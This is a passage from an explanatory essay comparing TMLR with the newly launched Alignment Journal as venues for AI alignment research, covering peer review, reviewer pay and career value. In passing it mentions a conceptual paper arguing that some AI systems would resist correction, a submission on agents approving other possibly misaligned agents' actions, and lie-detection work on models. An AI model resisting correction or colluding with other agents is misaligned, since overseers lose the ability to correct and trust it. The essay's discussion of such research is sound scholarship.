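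*Position* (2025), which covers machine learning in general, argues that conferences have no clear place for refutations and critiques, and no official process for correcting flawed papers they have accepted. It proposes a new conference track for this purpose. TMLR already publishes refutations and critiques, but readers of a flawed conference paper may never see one that appears in a separate journal.

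### Discussion with reviewers

Nobody in these accounts describes a particularly useful discussion with TMLR's reviewers. A few people who replied to Krueger argued that reviewers' feedback is valuable, but they were writing about academic review in general. One wrote that scientists can quickly tell you when an idea won't work technically, or when their field already discusses it under another name. Another, who writes for both journals and forums, said that reviewed work demands clearer thinking.

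A commenter who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong preferred the forum to journals because experts discuss journal articles in private and blog posts in public. This objection applies less to TMLR, which publishes its reviews and lets other OpenReview users comment.

The Alignment Journal's organisers, by contrast, think public review makes authors and reviewers less honest and more defensive. They also think it leaves readers with a long discussion in which people may not settle early disagreements until much later.

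### Slow or unsuitable reviewers

Robertson found that most TMLR decisions came later than expected from the journal's guidance. He points out that authors plan job applications and grant proposals around the expected date, so he suggests that the editors either bring in backup reviewers or publish typical waiting times. Here, too, he is the only one of these researchers to discuss TMLR specifically.

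More people complain about conference reviewers. One commenter with a job in mainstream machine learning called conference reviewing "atrocious", and the Alignment Journal's organisers describe the reviewers as rushed and weakly motivated. TMLR's action editors can choose reviewers for each paper separately, which should help them find relevant expertise, but they still have to find someone willing. In a survey of academic editors in general, cited by the Alignment Journal's organisers, 75% said that finding reviewers and getting them to accept was the hardest part of the job.

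### Recognition by employers

People discussing hiring mostly compare having a peer-reviewed paper with having none. One person who replied to Krueger wrote that failing to publish disqualifies researchers from jobs and funding. Another said people early in their careers struggle to be taken seriously without a record that outsiders can understand. Nanda prefers to do the most scientifically valuable work and adapt it for peer review at the end, but admits he is in a fortunate position and that others have real career reasons to publish.

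None of them ranks TMLR against NeurIPS, and no employer appears to have said publicly how it compares the two. A TMLR paper may count for less, since machine learning researchers usually publish at conferences and TMLR accepts a much larger share of the papers it reviews. But that is an inference, and the difference probably depends on the employer. A computer science department may count only papers at the large conferences, while a committee from another science may be more comfortable with a journal. A safety organisation may already have read the preprint. Applicants could learn more from the publications of people their preferred employer has recently hired than from a general ranking of venues.

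### Whether peer review reaches anyone new

Krueger recalls several conversations in which safety researchers outside universities told him that they could talk to one another, and that the people they wanted to reach were already their colleagues. He replied that strangers with valuable expertise can't contribute to work they don't know about. He also suggested that not publishing protects researchers from competition, though he admitted this was cynical.

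Many people replied, and they disagreed. Several thought that researchers avoid journals and conferences simply because publishing takes too much time. One, who works on neuroscience and AI safety, estimated that aiming for machine learning conferences would cut the amount of research some people do by half or more. He had reached many neuroscientists without publishing in their journals. He said that when he contacted people who had written peer-reviewed papers, they sometimes told him he might be the first outsider, apart from the referees, to have read the paper closely.

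Others said that informal writing keeps readers away. The commenter who disliked conference reviewing also found research on LessWrong harder to understand than academic papers, and had heard the same from colleagues. But this person advised putting a properly written paper on arXiv and skipping the conference. If an arXiv paper reaches the intended readers, TMLR adds formal recognition and criticism, but perhaps not many more readers.

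The disagreement is partly about incentives. One commenter argued that researchers publish too little because they do the work while other people get most of the benefit. Another answered that papers bring researchers jobs, grants and status, which gives them reason to spend too much time on publishing. Both could be right about different people, since a university rewards its staff for papers, while a funder worried about AI risk may be satisfied with a forum post.

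Large AI companies need a journal less to attract attention. *Rejoinder* (2026), part of a discussion of an experiment at ICML, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek release much of their research in reports that can't wait for peer review. It still defends peer review, arguing that an average reader can't reliably judge every new paper without some filter.

None of these accounts compares TMLR's readership with a conference's. Unlike TMLR, a conference guarantees its authors a chance to present. Authors who submit to TMLR avoid some of the work that Krueger's critics complain about, because they don't have to cut a paper to conference length or argue that it is important. They still have to answer three reviewers. Krueger has co-authored several TMLR surveys and evidently finds publishing there worth the effort.

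### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal's managing editors, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, think existing outlets leave a gap. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, they say some work needs more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but is unlikely to be accepted by a machine learning conference, for example because it doesn't improve a benchmark score. After inviting selected authors, they announced on 22 October 2026 that the journal was open for submissions.

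The Alignment Journal's organisers want papers whose claims would still matter if a model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. A theorem could qualify, as could "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong", according to the journal's statement of scope. A paper must be correct and improve our understanding of intelligent systems. It should also be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. For work that might merely be useful to someone at some time, the organisers recommend arXiv or venues that judge only correctness.

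TMLR is close to that description, so the two journals are not simply rivals. Gautam Kamath, one of TMLR's editors-in-chief, gave the organisers feedback on their plans.

The eight senior editors include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, who studies how to make AI systems act on their users' goals, and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical guarantees for safe agents. Paul Christiano, who originated RLHF, is one of seven advisers. For most papers, a senior editor recruits an action editor to lead the review.

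The table compares the two journals. Some of the Alignment Journal's entries come from plans that its organisers called tentative.

| | TMLR | Alignment Journal |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance criteria | Support for the claims and interest to some readers | Correctness, insight and value to alignment researchers |
| Authors' names | Hidden from reviewers | Public, on a required preprint |
| Review discussion | Public | Confidential, with a public summary if the paper is accepted |
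| Reviewers | Unpaid and anonymous | Paid, and named by default after acceptance |
| Expanded conference papers | Not accepted | Considered if they add enough |
| Open to all authors since | March 2022 | October 2026 |

Under an early proposal, reviewers would earn $100 plus $20 a page, double that for an excellent review, and extra for finishing early or writing the summary. Before any bonus, a reviewer would earn $500 for a 20-page paper and $2,100 for a 100-page survey. The organisers admit that editors on a budget might therefore favour short papers, but think this can be appropriate because long papers take more work to review. TMLR's reviewers are volunteers, so it doesn't have this reason to avoid long papers.

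The Alignment Journal's organisers tried paying reviewers for the proceedings of a 2025 conference called ODYSSEY. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to respond afterwards. The conference's deadlines may explain the prompt start, so the trial is weak evidence on whether payment makes reviewers faster. The organisers hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, but the journal is still too new to compare with TMLR on speed. In late October 2026, the Alignment Journal's website showed that a paper on delegating the approval of AI agents' actions to other agents, which might be misaligned, was under review.

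### A conceptual paper and an empirical paper

The conceptual paper described earlier, which argues in ordinary prose that certain AI systems would resist correction, would be hard to publish in TMLR. The Alignment Journal's scope includes decision theory and moral philosophy, so its editors could assess the argument as written, provided it is precise enough to refute.

Abram Demski submitted a paper to ODYSSEY about when an agent following a particular theory of decision-making would choose not to modify itself. In his public summary, the specialist reviewer Daniel Herrmann warns that the theorems need strong assumptions and that readers who expect surprising mathematics may be disappointed. He says the paper's contribution is to clarify concepts. A reviewer who didn't know this literature might have held the simple proofs against it. However, the organisers chose this example to promote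 their format, so other summaries may be less helpful.

Philosophy that is more speculative may still belong on a forum. When a reader asked about such work, one organiser replied that seeming even slightly soft could hurt a new journal.

By contrast, TMLR could accept the revised lie-detection paper described earlier, but the Alignment Journal's editors would probably reject it without review because it contains no formal claim about what such findings can establish.

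The team could try to add such a claim. If every lie in the data follows an instruction to lie, and no honest answer does, then a perfect lie detector and a perfect instruction detector give identical answers on that data, and adding more data of the same kind won't help. This is true of any model, but it is too obvious to be much of an insight. The team would need a less obvious result, such as a proof of how many examples of a different kind are enough to tell the detectors apart.

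Replications of experiments also have a better chance at TMLR than at the Alignment Journal. One of the journal's organisers said before its launch that they did not yet plan to support replications of empirical work. The journal's current scope includes refutations of published results, so a failed replication might qualify if it contributes to theory, but a successful one probably wouldn't.

### Specialists or the wider field

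A specialist journal can find reviewers who understand why a problem matters for alignment, and its summaries could help funders and researchers in other fields decide which results to trust. These benefits matter most for work that general reviewers would misunderstand. A specialist journal is less useful for Krueger's aim of reaching machine learning researchers who don't already follow alignment. The organisers hope to bring in reviewers from neighbouring fields, partly by using language models to find them, but recruiting a few outside reviewers doesn't mean the journal will reach a wide audience.

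Authors also take a risk with a new journal. The Alignment Journal depends on donations and has thanked one fund for its first year of support. Its organisers acknowledge that the project could fail but promise to keep accepted papers online. The risk matters less to an established researcher than to a student who needs employers to recognise the journal's name.

Authors can't publish the same paper in both TMLR and the Alignment Journal, but a team could send its theory to the Alignment Journal and its experiments to TMLR, provided the two papers don't overlap.
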